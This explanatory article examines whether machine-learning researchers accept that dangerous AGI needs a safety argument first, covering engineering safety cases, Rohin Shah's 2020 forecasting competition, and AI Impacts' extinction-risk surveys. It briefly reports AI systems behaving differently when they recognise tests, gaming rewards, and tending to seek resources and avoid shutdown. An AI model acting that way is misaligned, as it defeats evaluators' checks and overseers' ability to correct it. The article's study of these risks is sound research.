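# Do machine-learning researchers agree that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built?

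## What would researchers be agreeing to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Definitions vary, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter one that requires human-level performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

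Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues also include human values and norms, and note that these may be the developer's, the user's or society's. The difference matters because a system that serves its user perfectly may still harm everyone else. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The usual worry about AGI is that a very capable system with aims its makers did not intend might permanently escape their control.

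Some observers think machine-learning researchers already agree that if AGI is dangerous, nobody should build it without a good argument that it is safe. On this view, researchers disagree only about when AGI will arrive and how much safety work has to come first. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned a version of this idea into a forecasting question in 2020. Whether the view is right depends a good deal on what counts as "a good argument that it is safe". Engineers in other industries have been writing such arguments for about sixty years.

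### Safety arguments and safety cases

A safety argument is a reasoned case, open to challenge, that a given system will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers have a formal version called a safety case, which is a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), safety in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport had until then mostly meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt the rules, because a developer could follow all of them without considering how the whole system might fail. The aerospace, defence, healthcare and self-driving car industries have since adopted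 safety cases too.

The burden of proof is the part of this tradition that matters most for AGI. Reviewers of a safety case assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls this principle "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, and describes it as a cornerstone of nuclear regulation.

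A safety case has three main parts, which are a claim, an argument and evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. Their top claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. They argue that the model is not capable enough to do harm on that scale even if it tried. They break this argument into smaller claims that the model falls short of particular dangerous abilities ("red lines"). The evidence includes a record of how experts chose the red lines, the model's test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make it misbehave, and a forecast of how much better it might get after release. The case allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds that allowance,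 the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-term systems.

A developer could run every test in that sketch, get a reassuring result each time, and still have no safety case. Suppose the model fails every task in a test of bioweapons knowledge. Someone still has to argue that the experts drew the red line in the right place, that the testers got the model to do its best, and that the model did not act differently because it recognised the test. On the last point, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also warn that risks are not necessarily low just because a team of testers finds none.

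OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example. The company, which makes ChatGPT, gave some of its staff limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access. The original tests may have been good at testing what they covered, but there was no sound argument that a model that passed them was safe to use.

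Feakins and colleagues make the same point with aircraft engines. Engineers call an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. They test engines by firing birds at them, but this is one step among many, and nobody would accept "the test planes did not crash" on its own. Feakins and colleagues also find cases in the AI literature where no argument links the evidence to the safety claim. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on the evidence.

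### How far AI safety cases have got

The argument in the sketch is that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. Most of that argument would not apply to AGI, more or less by definition. Buhl and colleagues see two ways to replace it. A developer could argue that the safeguards around a system will hold, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, which is a claim about alignment. In 2024 they conceded that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. OpenAI similarly admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company has introduced safety cases, but for this reason it depends heavily on cutting its models off from the internet during training.

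The supposed agreement is demanding, because anyone who thinks that AGI is dangerous and that nobody should build it without a safety argument is, for now, accepting a delay of unknown length.

Safety cases are hard to write for AI partly because the method was developed for a different kind of machine. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training and its behaviour changes with the prompt. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) reports that the British nuclear industry does not regard AI as a mature technology, and that writing a safety case for a single AI robot on a nuclear site can look difficult or even impossible.

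A second problem is whether a safety case would come before AGI is built. In the older industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly written theirs for release, after the developer has already made the system. Such a case might justify selling AGI but not having built it, and it comes too late if the danger starts during training. There are signs that this is changing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. However, it treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

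A finished safety case may not mean much. Engineers speak of "paper safety" when the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this danger is growing. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but people under time pressure can now use AI tools to produce a coherent-looking one without that understanding. The researchers propose that decision-makers show separately that they can explain, predict and challenge the case, but have not yet tried out the tests they devised for this.

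Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are the right approach. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do. So a researcher could reasonably want a safety argument for AGI without wanting a safety case in the engineers' sense.

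### Four propositions that people run together

The supposed agreement is easy to confuse with its neighbours. There are four separate propositions here:

- Danger: AGI is dangerous.
- The conditional: if AGI is dangerous, nobody should build it without a safety argument.
- Date: AGI will arrive by a certain date.
- Effort: researchers must do a certain amount of safety work first.

Accepting the conditional, or "conditional agreement", does not commit a researcher to any of the other claims. A researcher who thinks AGI will be harmless because software only does what people tell it to do can accept the conditional without changing her view, just as someone who trusts a bridge can agree that nobody should drive over an unsound one. A colleague who thinks AGI would be very dangerous but is at least a century away can also accept it, while rejecting every date forecasters propose and changing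 nothing about his work this year.

It is slightly harder to imagine someone rejecting the proposition about effort. A researcher might expect dangerous AGI within five years and still see no need for a large programme of safety research, because she thinks ordinary engineering will produce the safety argument. She believes that any team that understands AI well enough to build AGI will also understand it well enough to show that it is safe. She may be badly wrong about this, but her position is consistent.

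A researcher who rejects the conditional thinks AGI is dangerous but would build it without a safety argument, perhaps because a rival would otherwise build it first, or because the diseases it might cure seem worth the risk. Whether machine-learning researchers agree depends on how many of them hold this view. A survey of how much researchers worry about AGI therefore neither confirms nor refutes the agreement.

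Two people can also accept the conditional and mean quite different things by it, because "dangerous" has no agreed threshold. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that AGI causes human extinction at 5%. Spread evenly over fifty years, that is still about ten thousand times the yearly limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and their limit concerned a thousand deaths. By the standards of high-hazard engineering, her estimate plainly makes AGI dangerous, but she may well think of herself as someone who expects things to go fine. The nuclear industry rarely faces this problem, because nobody doubts that a reactor core can kill people. Researchers do dispute whether AGI is dangerous, so the conditional is a weaker commitment than the rule that nuclear engineers work under.

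Researchers could also take "safety argument" to mean anything from a good set of tests to the level of assurance that people expect of an airliner. Barrett and colleagues describe the step from everyday reliability to aviation's standard as a "massive increase in rigour and evidence". It also matters who judges the argument. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer (ideally an independent one) checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. A researcher who would let the developer judge its own case is agreeing to a much weaker requirement.

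### Which researchers?

"The machine-learning community" could mean at least four overlapping groups. Researchers who publish at big AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML are by far the largest, and the research group AI Impacts has surveyed them several times since 2016. Most of them work on something far narrower than AGI. Some presumably first consider the question when they take the survey, so their answers may be first reactions more than settled views.

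Governments and journalists listen to the most cited academics, but there are so few of them that the majority view can shift when a handful change their minds. The cutoff also matters, because the top fifty and the top thousand might well give different answers.

Staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, see new systems and their failures before outsiders do. It isn't clear whether working there makes them more or less worried about the dangers of AGI. Their salaries and shares give them a reason to play down the dangers, but many join because they think AGI is close and will matter enormously, and people who believe that may take the dangers more seriously than the average conference author does.

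Safety specialists know the arguments best, but their agreement that AGI is dangerous is less informative than any other group's, because many of them chose the field because of that danger. Their views on whether dangerous AGI would need a safety argument before it is built are more informative, since they disagree about what such an argument should look like. Feakins and colleagues write as assurance researchers trained in the methods of aviation and nuclear power. They largely criticize alignment researchers, who they think borrowed the term "safety case" without adopting much of the method.

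Which group matters depends on what we want to learn. Conference authors or leading academics are the natural people to ask about the state of scientific opinion. The views of frontier developers' staff and managers matter far more for predicting whether someone will build AGI without a safety argument, because one determined company could go ahead even if 90% of conference authors thought a safety argument was necessary. Expert reports are no substitute for surveying either group. More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. But its text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, and it makes no policy recommendations, so we cannot use it to count how many contributors would accept the conditional.

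## What happened when someone tried to measure the agreement?

In July 2020, Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, asked when a majority of top AGI researchers would agree with the safety community's concerns. Because the answer depends on who counts as a researcher and what counts as agreeing, he tried to define both. Ought, a research organisation developing a forecasting tool called Elicit, built a public competition around his question on the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

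Shah described a survey that he could in principle carry out, forecast its result, and revised the forecast after reading what the entrants wrote. The exercise produced a careful definition of agreement and much argument about how far off agreement was. Nobody interviewed any researchers, so it produced no new data on what they think.

### Shah's three tests

In the announcement, Ought's *Competition*, Shah imagines talking to every top AI researcher once a year. He would not explain AI safety to them, only find out what they already believed. After each conversation he would answer three yes-or-no questions:

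- Work: is this person's research related to AGI? (Research on AGI safety counts.)
- Understanding: does this person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
- Waiting: does this person agree that at least one of those concerns is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

By "top" researchers he meant the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia, a choice he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. He would calculate what share of those whose work relates to AGI also pass the tests of understanding and waiting. The forecast is for the year that share reaches 50%.

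A researcher needed to grasp three ideas to pass the understanding test in 2020. The first was reward gaming, which happens when an AI system scores well on its developers' measure of success without doing what they wanted. The second was instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The third was the difficulty of value learning, which means getting a machine to learn what people care about. Shah left out inner alignment (whether a trained system has adopted the goal its developers trained it towards) because safety researchers had not yet agreed that it was important.

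Shah's tests cover more than agreement with the conditional. They also depend on whether a researcher thinks AGI is dangerous, and they include a knowledge test. A researcher who thinks AGI will be harmless can accept the conditional, but she sees no unsolved concern, so Shah would have to count her as a No on waiting. Almost anyone who passes must accept the conditional, but many who accept it would fail, so a low score would not show that researchers reject it.

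The tests are looser in one respect, because Shah asks about superintelligence. He pointed out that a majority could form after AI had reached roughly human-level reasoning, since there would still be AI researchers to persuade. A majority that formed then would be too late to hold back AGI.

### Thirty-two per cent or eighty per cent?

Suppose that 100 of the top researchers work on AGI. Forty of them understand the concerns, and 32 of those 40 would wait. Shah divides by everyone who works on AGI:

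32 ÷ 100 = 32%

Someone who divides only by the researchers who understand the concerns gets a very different number:

32 ÷ 40 = 80%

Both calculations are correct, but agreement looks like a minority view in the first and close to a consensus in the second. In this example, Shah's figure could not rise above 40% even if every informed researcher wanted to wait, because the other 60 fail the understanding test whatever they think about waiting. An ordinary pollster would ask all 100 researchers whether to wait, and could get any result from 32% to 92%, depending on how the 60 uninformed ones answered.

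One entrant in the competition mixed up these two denominators. The entrant guessed that about nine of the 20 most cited AI researchers on Google Scholar understood the concerns, and that seven of those nine would want to wait. This suggested that a majority might already agree, and the entrant gave a 65% chance that the survey would show a majority within the first couple of years. The entrant then noticed the mistake of dividing by the researchers who understood the concerns, when Shah divides by all those working on AGI. If all 20 worked on AGI, the same guesses would give seven out of 20, or 35%. The entrant's corrected estimate was about a third, or a quarter after allowing for less concern in industry.

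People who follow the safety debate can easily overestimate how much of the field agrees. They mostly hear from researchers who know the arguments, so they could reasonably put the figure at 80%.

### Why Shah wanted a consensus, and when he expected one

Shah thought that every realistic plan for dealing with an AI risk before deployment needs prestigious researchers to agree that the risk is real. Safer techniques usually have an extra cost, which safety researchers call the "alignment tax". A company will pay it only if its decision-makers think they have to, and its senior researchers influence their views. Governments probably defer to prestigious experts too. Shah counted only researchers working on AGI because a company that knows it can build AGI will probably ignore anyone who thinks it can't.

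Shah didn't expect his colleagues to agree on the dangers very soon, though he was not especially pessimistic about the technology. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he had partially endorsed the argument that AI will be safe by default.

Shah spent about 30 minutes on his first forecast, or prior. He expected the process to begin with a warning shot, a visible but non-catastrophic AI failure that changes minds about the risk. An excellent paper or a series of such events might also start it. Influential researchers would begin to take the concerns seriously, and the rest of the field would follow over the next one to ten years. He had seen ideas spread quickly before, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, had a fairly large effect and work on fairness and bias soon became mainstream.

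His median estimate was that AI would reach roughly human-level reasoning in 20 years. He expected serious warning shots a few years before that, and expected researchers to take some years after them to change their minds. His median estimate for when a majority would agree, if one ever did, was therefore also about 20 years.

He was far from sure that it would. He gave a 10% chance that there would be no significant warning shot before superintelligence, perhaps because AI improved too abruptly, or because safety techniques worked well on earlier systems and then failed on AGI. He gave another 15% to the possibility that researchers would see the warnings and not respond, or would take forever to agree. That makes 25% for never. He added about 10% for everything happening after 2100, or for the safety community disappearing first. His prior was therefore:

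- 0.1% that a majority already agreed
- about 35% for a majority within 20 years
- about 30% for one between then and 2100
- 35% for one after 2100 or never

The last outcome, "after 2100", covers very different futures. Shah would have recorded it if superintelligence killed everyone before a majority formed, or if superintelligence turned out to be perfectly benevolent and everyone realised there had been nothing to worry about.

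Another entrant thought a majority might form more suddenly than Shah expected, and for stranger reasons. The entrant compared it to the office closures at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the evidence for closing had been there for some time before fear and social pressure moved everyone at once. Shah replied that he had already assumed something similar. He expected striking demonstrations to be the main cause of the change in opinion, and accepted that they might have little to do with the actual reasons for concern.

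This is hard to reconcile with Shah's test of understanding. A frightening failure could persuade most of the field to wait even if nobody learned about instrumental convergence from it, and Shah would then have to leave the newly persuaded researchers out of his count.

An entrant also suggested a check that needs no story about warning shots. Laplace's rule is a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened yet. If a field has gone *n* years without a majority, the chance of one within the next *m* years is

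*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

The entrant counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that plausibly founded the field, which makes *n* 64 and the chance within 20 years 20 ÷ 85, or about 24%. Shah answered that one could just as well start in 2014 with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which felt to him like the first real attempt to reach the AI community. Then *n* is 6 and the chance is 20 ÷ 27, or about 74%. Shah's own 35% falls between the two, but this is weak support for it because the choice of starting year can triple the answer.

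### Does agreement come free?

Several entrants thought that Shah was much too pessimistic about the present. One argued that once researchers admit that AGI has safety problems, they will automatically agree that "we should fix the problems first", because they expect this to happen anyway. In this entrant's view, most AGI researchers think that AGI is a long way off and that engineers will find practical solutions in the meantime, such as better ways to give a system feedback.

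If this is right, it explains why the conditional might be very popular, and it is also a reason not to rely on that popularity. The conditional doesn't logically depend on dates, but people may find it easy to accept largely because of the dates they have in mind. A researcher who expects the solutions decades before AGI gives up nothing by promising to wait for them. If AGI comes early and the solutions don't, she will have to choose for the first time between waiting and building, and her earlier answer is weak evidence of which she'll choose.

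Benjamin Rachbach, who worked at Ought, instead thought that many AI researchers really dislike the idea that safety concerns are serious enough to slow their research at all. Neither he nor the other entrant offered data on this. Both may have been right, since researchers might gladly accept a delay in the abstract but resent any suggestion that it could apply to them.

Shah agreed that researchers' lack of understanding was a bigger obstacle than unwillingness to wait, though he was less optimistic about their willingness than the first entrant, who believed a clear majority of AGI researchers could already talk sensibly about reward gaming. Shah found this plausible, but his test also required them to understand instrumental convergence and value learning. Rachbach guessed that a newcomer could learn enough from 30 minutes of reading to pass the test. Shah said he might have guessed an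 hour. He added that the researcher would first need a reason to do the reading, and would then have to find the right sources among a thousand blog posts, with little guidance on which ones matter.

Shah seems right about this. An idea can be easy to learn and still unknown to most people who could learn it. According to The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026), only 21% of the 111 AI experts in a 2025 survey had heard of instrumental convergence.

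Some entrants cited older evidence that researchers were worried. One quoted a 2016 survey of conference authors in which nearly half wanted society to give safety research more priority. Another cited a 2017 paper by Seth Baum, who found 45 AGI projects and looked up their positions on safety. Twelve were working on safety, three acknowledged the issue but had no dedicated work on it, two dismissed it, and 28 had no stated position.

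This did not impress Shah much. He thought that most people believe in being careful with hugely important technologies, and so will say that safety is important or that AGI might be bad without having much idea why. His objection applies to nearly every survey of researchers' opinions. It matters less if we only want to know whether researchers accept the conditional, because a general belief in caution may be enough for that.

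### The divide between subfields

Ethan Perez, another entrant, thought that agreement depended heavily on a researcher's field. In his experience, people who work on reinforcement learning were much more likely to agree with safety concerns. They have often seen systems find absurd ways to earn a reward, which makes it easy to imagine an AGI doing the same. Many scientists at DeepMind and OpenAI, which then relied heavily on reinforcement learning, already agreed. Perez saw almost no understanding of the concerns among language researchers. He looked through the 100 most cited and recognised one who was probably sympathetic. He found a similar result for computer vision.

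Perez also believed that more than half of AGI-related researchers worked outside reinforcement learning, and would continue to. Suppose that 60 out of 100 do, and that only three of those 60 pass Shah's tests. Even if all 40 reinforcement learning researchers pass, the total is 43%, short of a majority. Perez concluded that the field would need a warning shot from a language or vision system, and that this might not come until around the time of AGI. He wanted Shah to move the whole forecast about five years later.

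Shah called this an important point that he had not considered. He lowered his probability for the next five to ten years, but would not push his whole forecast back. He expected it to become clearer which subfields were relevant to AGI, and safety researchers to adapt their arguments to those subfields.

Perez's evidence was weak, because failing to recognise someone as sympathetic doesn't show that they aren't. The divide also matters less now than it seemed to in 2020. Frontier developers now train their language models with reinforcement learning, so language researchers have many more chances to see reward gaming for themselves.

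Another entrant drew the opposite conclusion from the restriction to AGI researchers, arguing that agreement could be higher than Shah guessed because the restriction excludes most of mainstream AI, including many of the researchers who get the most media coverage. However, Shah interpreted "related to AGI" broadly, which brings many of the language researchers back in.

### What counts as "building"?

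The most serious objection, raised by an entrant, was that "build superintelligent AGI" in the waiting test could mean anything from theoretical work that might one day help someone build it to the last phase of training a complete system. If it means theoretical work, almost nobody who works on AGI will agree to wait, because they would be admitting that they were already acting irresponsibly. If it means the last phase of training, the entrant guessed (and hoped) that well over 50% already agreed.

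So the same researchers, with the same opinions, could produce a result near 0% or a comfortable majority. The entrant also noticed that the vagueness makes it easy to agree. Researchers can nearly always decide that this year's work is not building superintelligence, and then concede that the safety problems should come first, "since that can always mean later".

Shah answered that he had in mind something like the final phase of training a fully working AGI. Rachbach asked about a researcher who thinks that some concerns remain but that the field should cautiously build things that look more and more like AGI. Shah said this researcher would probably count as a Yes, though he might push for a clearer answer by asking whether a team should go ahead with a training run it believes would produce AGI.

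This question is much better and removes most of the ambiguity, but it works only if the team can tell in advance which run will produce AGI. If each system is somewhat more capable than the last, the team may never face a run that will obviously do so. Its members could sincerely pass Shah's waiting test every year and still start every run. A researcher who counts as a Yes because she would stop before the last step has also agreed to much less than an engineer in the nuclear industry, who has to start the safety case at the design stage.

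### How Shah changed his mind

After the competition closed, Shah revised his forecast. He raised the chance that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the chance that a majority would form after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. He conceded that the 0.1% had been far too confident, and seems to have meant 1%.

Shah's new forecast gave more probability to both the early and late ends, so the probability of a majority forming between 2020 and 2100 fell from about 65% to 57%. Ought described the new forecast as more uncertain and a bit more optimistic. The uncertainty is clear, but the optimism is hard to see in these figures, since Shah added more to the late end than to the early one. Rachbach, who thought there was a 60% chance that no majority would form by 2100, was one influence on the late end. His reasons included a 50% chance of a global catastrophe that would stop people thinking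 about AI safety. Shah thought the chance of such a catastrophe was closer to 10%, but still moved some probability past 2100.

The entries are poor evidence of what the entrants believed, because Ought paid its one $200 prize for the closest prediction of Shah's posterior. Perez, who won, thought agreement was further off than Shah did, but predicted that Shah would become more optimistic, because most of the other comments were.

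Rachbach's own estimate was a 25% chance that a majority already agreed. Shah ended at 3%. Some of the gap may be because Shah had read the other comments before making his estimate and Rachbach had not. But they disagreed about what researchers thought in 2020, so a few dozen interviews could have done much to settle the question.

Nobody appears to have carried out those interviews since. Shah returned to the forecast about four years later, in a comment under Ought's post. He thought the share was probably still below half and that understanding was still the obstacle, since he doubted that AGI researchers would bring up instrumental convergence in the sort of conversation he had described. He also now thought he had chosen the wrong question. He had wanted to know whether the AI community agreed enough for companies and governments to act, and he thought a question that captured this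 would have resolved as yes, probably some time in 2023.

Shah had included the understanding test because he wanted the experts governments consult to know what the concerns are. But he had missed that only a few of them need to. A small group with deep understanding can give good policy advice, while a much larger group supports them without following the details. In that case his measure might never get near 50%, and governance could still go well.

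This is only one researcher's reading of the public debate, and he qualified it by saying that people working on AI governance were still mainly concerned with misuse, where someone deliberately does harm with AI, and less with misalignment. A researcher who wants rules against AI-assisted bioweapons may not agree that superintelligence should wait.

A large group of supporters also might not help much with the problem Shah began with, which was getting companies to pay for safer techniques. Researchers who support safety in general but don't know what a particular technique protects against may quickly decide that it costs too much.

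## How dangerous do machine-learning researchers think AGI is?

Shah never carried out his interviews, but AI Impacts has asked a much larger group about the danger. Since 2016 it has run four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In the latest round, which it carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, compared with 5% in 2023.

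These numbers measure how dangerous researchers think AGI is, not how many agree that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built. But if most researchers saw no danger at all, their agreement would make little practical difference, because they wouldn't think the requirement applied to any AGI.

### Who answers the survey

The first two rounds of the survey, in 2016 and 2022, went to researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and had 352 and 738 respondents. The 2023 round added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and had 2,778 respondents. The fullest account of the latest round is from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. Of the 2,052 people who responded, AI Impacts analysed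 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find an address for, rather than hand-picking experts. It pays respondents (about $50 each in 2023), announces the survey in advance and sends many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

Even so, only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts says this is normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%.

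A normal response rate can still be a problem. In the latest round, about 760 people gave a chance of 10% or more, which is under 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. If everyone else thought the risk was negligible, the survey would badly misrepresent the field. Non-respondents are very unlikely to be so different, but the only way to show this is to look at who takes part and why.

A common suspicion is that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how a strongly self-selected group answers. It reports the responses of an audience at Harvard University to a slightly altered version of the ESPAI's main extinction question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The change in wording and the two years between the surveys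 may explain some of the gap between these answers and the ESPAI's, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are clearly an unusual group.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think that its respondents are not unusually worried about extinction. Most of them don't know in advance that the survey covers extinction, which first comes up on the third page of questions. Few leave when they find out: in 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts also calculated that the median would still be 5% if the people who dropped out or skipped an extinction question were all the least worried ones.

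The most persuasive check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal", which is a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. AI Impacts then looked only at people who had thought about the subject little or very little, such as those who could remember it coming up in conversation a few times. Their median was also 5%. People with so little interest in the subject probably didn't take the survey to raise the alarm.

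The known biases in who responded don't all push the results in the same direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so a balanced sample might have been more worried in that respect.

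These checks are enough to reject the idea that safety activists produced the 5% median. They are less helpful for ruling out bias from people who don't respond because they think the exercise is silly. AI Impacts knows of a few such people, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could make up around 10% of non-respondents. The checks also concern the 2023 round. The response rate then fell by a third while the median doubled, so a change in who answered could explain part of the rise.

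### What a median of 10% means

AI Impacts sends most of its questions to a random 5–50% of respondents so that it can cover more subjects without making the survey longer. It randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question, and over 90% answered one version or another. Some critics saw that only about a quarter of respondents had answered one of these versions and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped the question.

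The question has three versions. The general one is how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction, or to a loss of human power that is about as lasting and severe. The second covers only the next hundred years. The third covers only cases where this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI.

Every respondent is also asked how likely it is that the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. HLMI is the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts reports that the median answer to this question was the same in 2016 and 2023, and that the medians for the different questions have been at least 5% in every year.

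For the general version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the 2023 results and Portfolio the 2024 ones:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the whole survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance of extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same median for 2024 and rounds the mean to 18%. Portfolio also reports that, of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

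The mean is well above the median because a few people give very high numbers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the December 2024 answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. Seven imaginary researchers are enough to reproduce the whole pattern:

0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 72%

The median is the middle answer, 10%. The mean is the total divided by seven:

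128 ÷ 7 = 18.3%

If the most worried researcher changed her answer from 72% to 100%, the mean would rise to 22.3% and the median would stay at 10%. Only one of the seven researchers put the chance at 10%, and their answers ranged from 0% to 72%, so the median does not represent a shared view.

People often misread the survey by treating the median answer as a view that researchers share. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 round were all variations on researchers thinking there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. An accurate headline for the 2024 round could have been that about half of the respondents put the chance at 10% or more and the rest put it lower.

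Researchers disagree widely. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of researchers' 2023 answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%, while the same range for AI language models was only 3.5% to 15.8%. A typical chatbot's answer of "10%" therefore makes human researchers seem to agree more than they do.

Roughly three-quarters of respondents put the chance of extinction at 1% or more, and even 1% is far above the limit in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. By that standard, a large majority of them think advanced AI is dangerous. Hanania concludes from the 2024 answers that "the field can't agree on anything". That is fair if we want a number from researchers, but we may only need to know whether they think the danger is large enough to require a safety argument.

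### What the question leaves open

The general question is about the total chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which depends not only on how dangerous AGI would be but also on whether anyone ever builds it and what people do about the danger. Two researchers could both answer 1%, one because she thinks AGI is impossible, and the other because he thinks AGI would be lethal by default but is confident that nobody will build it until they can show it is safe. The second researcher strongly supports the claim that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built, but the results don't distinguish him from someone who isn't worried.

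The question about HLMI avoids the first of these problems, because it is about the effects of machines that can do everything people can. But it still has the second, since respondents have to guess how careful everyone will be.

The outcome is also vague. "Disempowerment" could mean that an AI system seizes control, or that people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Extinction could include terrorists using AI to design a virus that kills everyone, without any system escaping its makers' control. AI Impacts points out that different versions of the question get similar medians. This is good evidence that one odd phrase didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show what respondents were imagining. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a misaligned AGI takes over.

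Another objection is that respondents don't have settled beliefs about this and make up a number when asked. The survey itself contains good evidence for this objection. Extinction because humans can't control AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But in 2023 the median answer was 10% for extinction because humans can't control AI and 5% for extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted herself, but random groups of this size should not differ in this direction if people were answering from careful estimates.

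Part of the explanation may be that people tend to give round numbers. If many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. This may also be why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024 while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The doubling doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried.

Respondents' other forecasts are also hard to reconcile. They gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. The blogger thezvi objects in *AI Impacts Survey* that machines with a completely different design from people, and able to do everything better, would be vastly better from the first day. He may be reading too much into "vastly", but respondents also give dates decades apart for two milestones that sound almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario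 Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, reports that experts' survey answers depend heavily on how questions are framed and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

AI Impacts says that the answers "should be treated as rough estimates" and that there is little reason to think them very reliable. It also considers whether people who aren't used to probabilities may say "5%" when they mean something far smaller. This probably happens sometimes, but a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less, so many of them were willing to give very low numbers.

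The survey is good evidence that many researchers aren't confident that AI is safe, even if their answers are rough guesses. AI Impacts' best defence of it is that people used to assume that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a strong reason for everyone else to relax if it were true. The survey is much weaker evidence for any particular figure, so it would be a poor basis for a policy that made sense at 10% but not at 5%.

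### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

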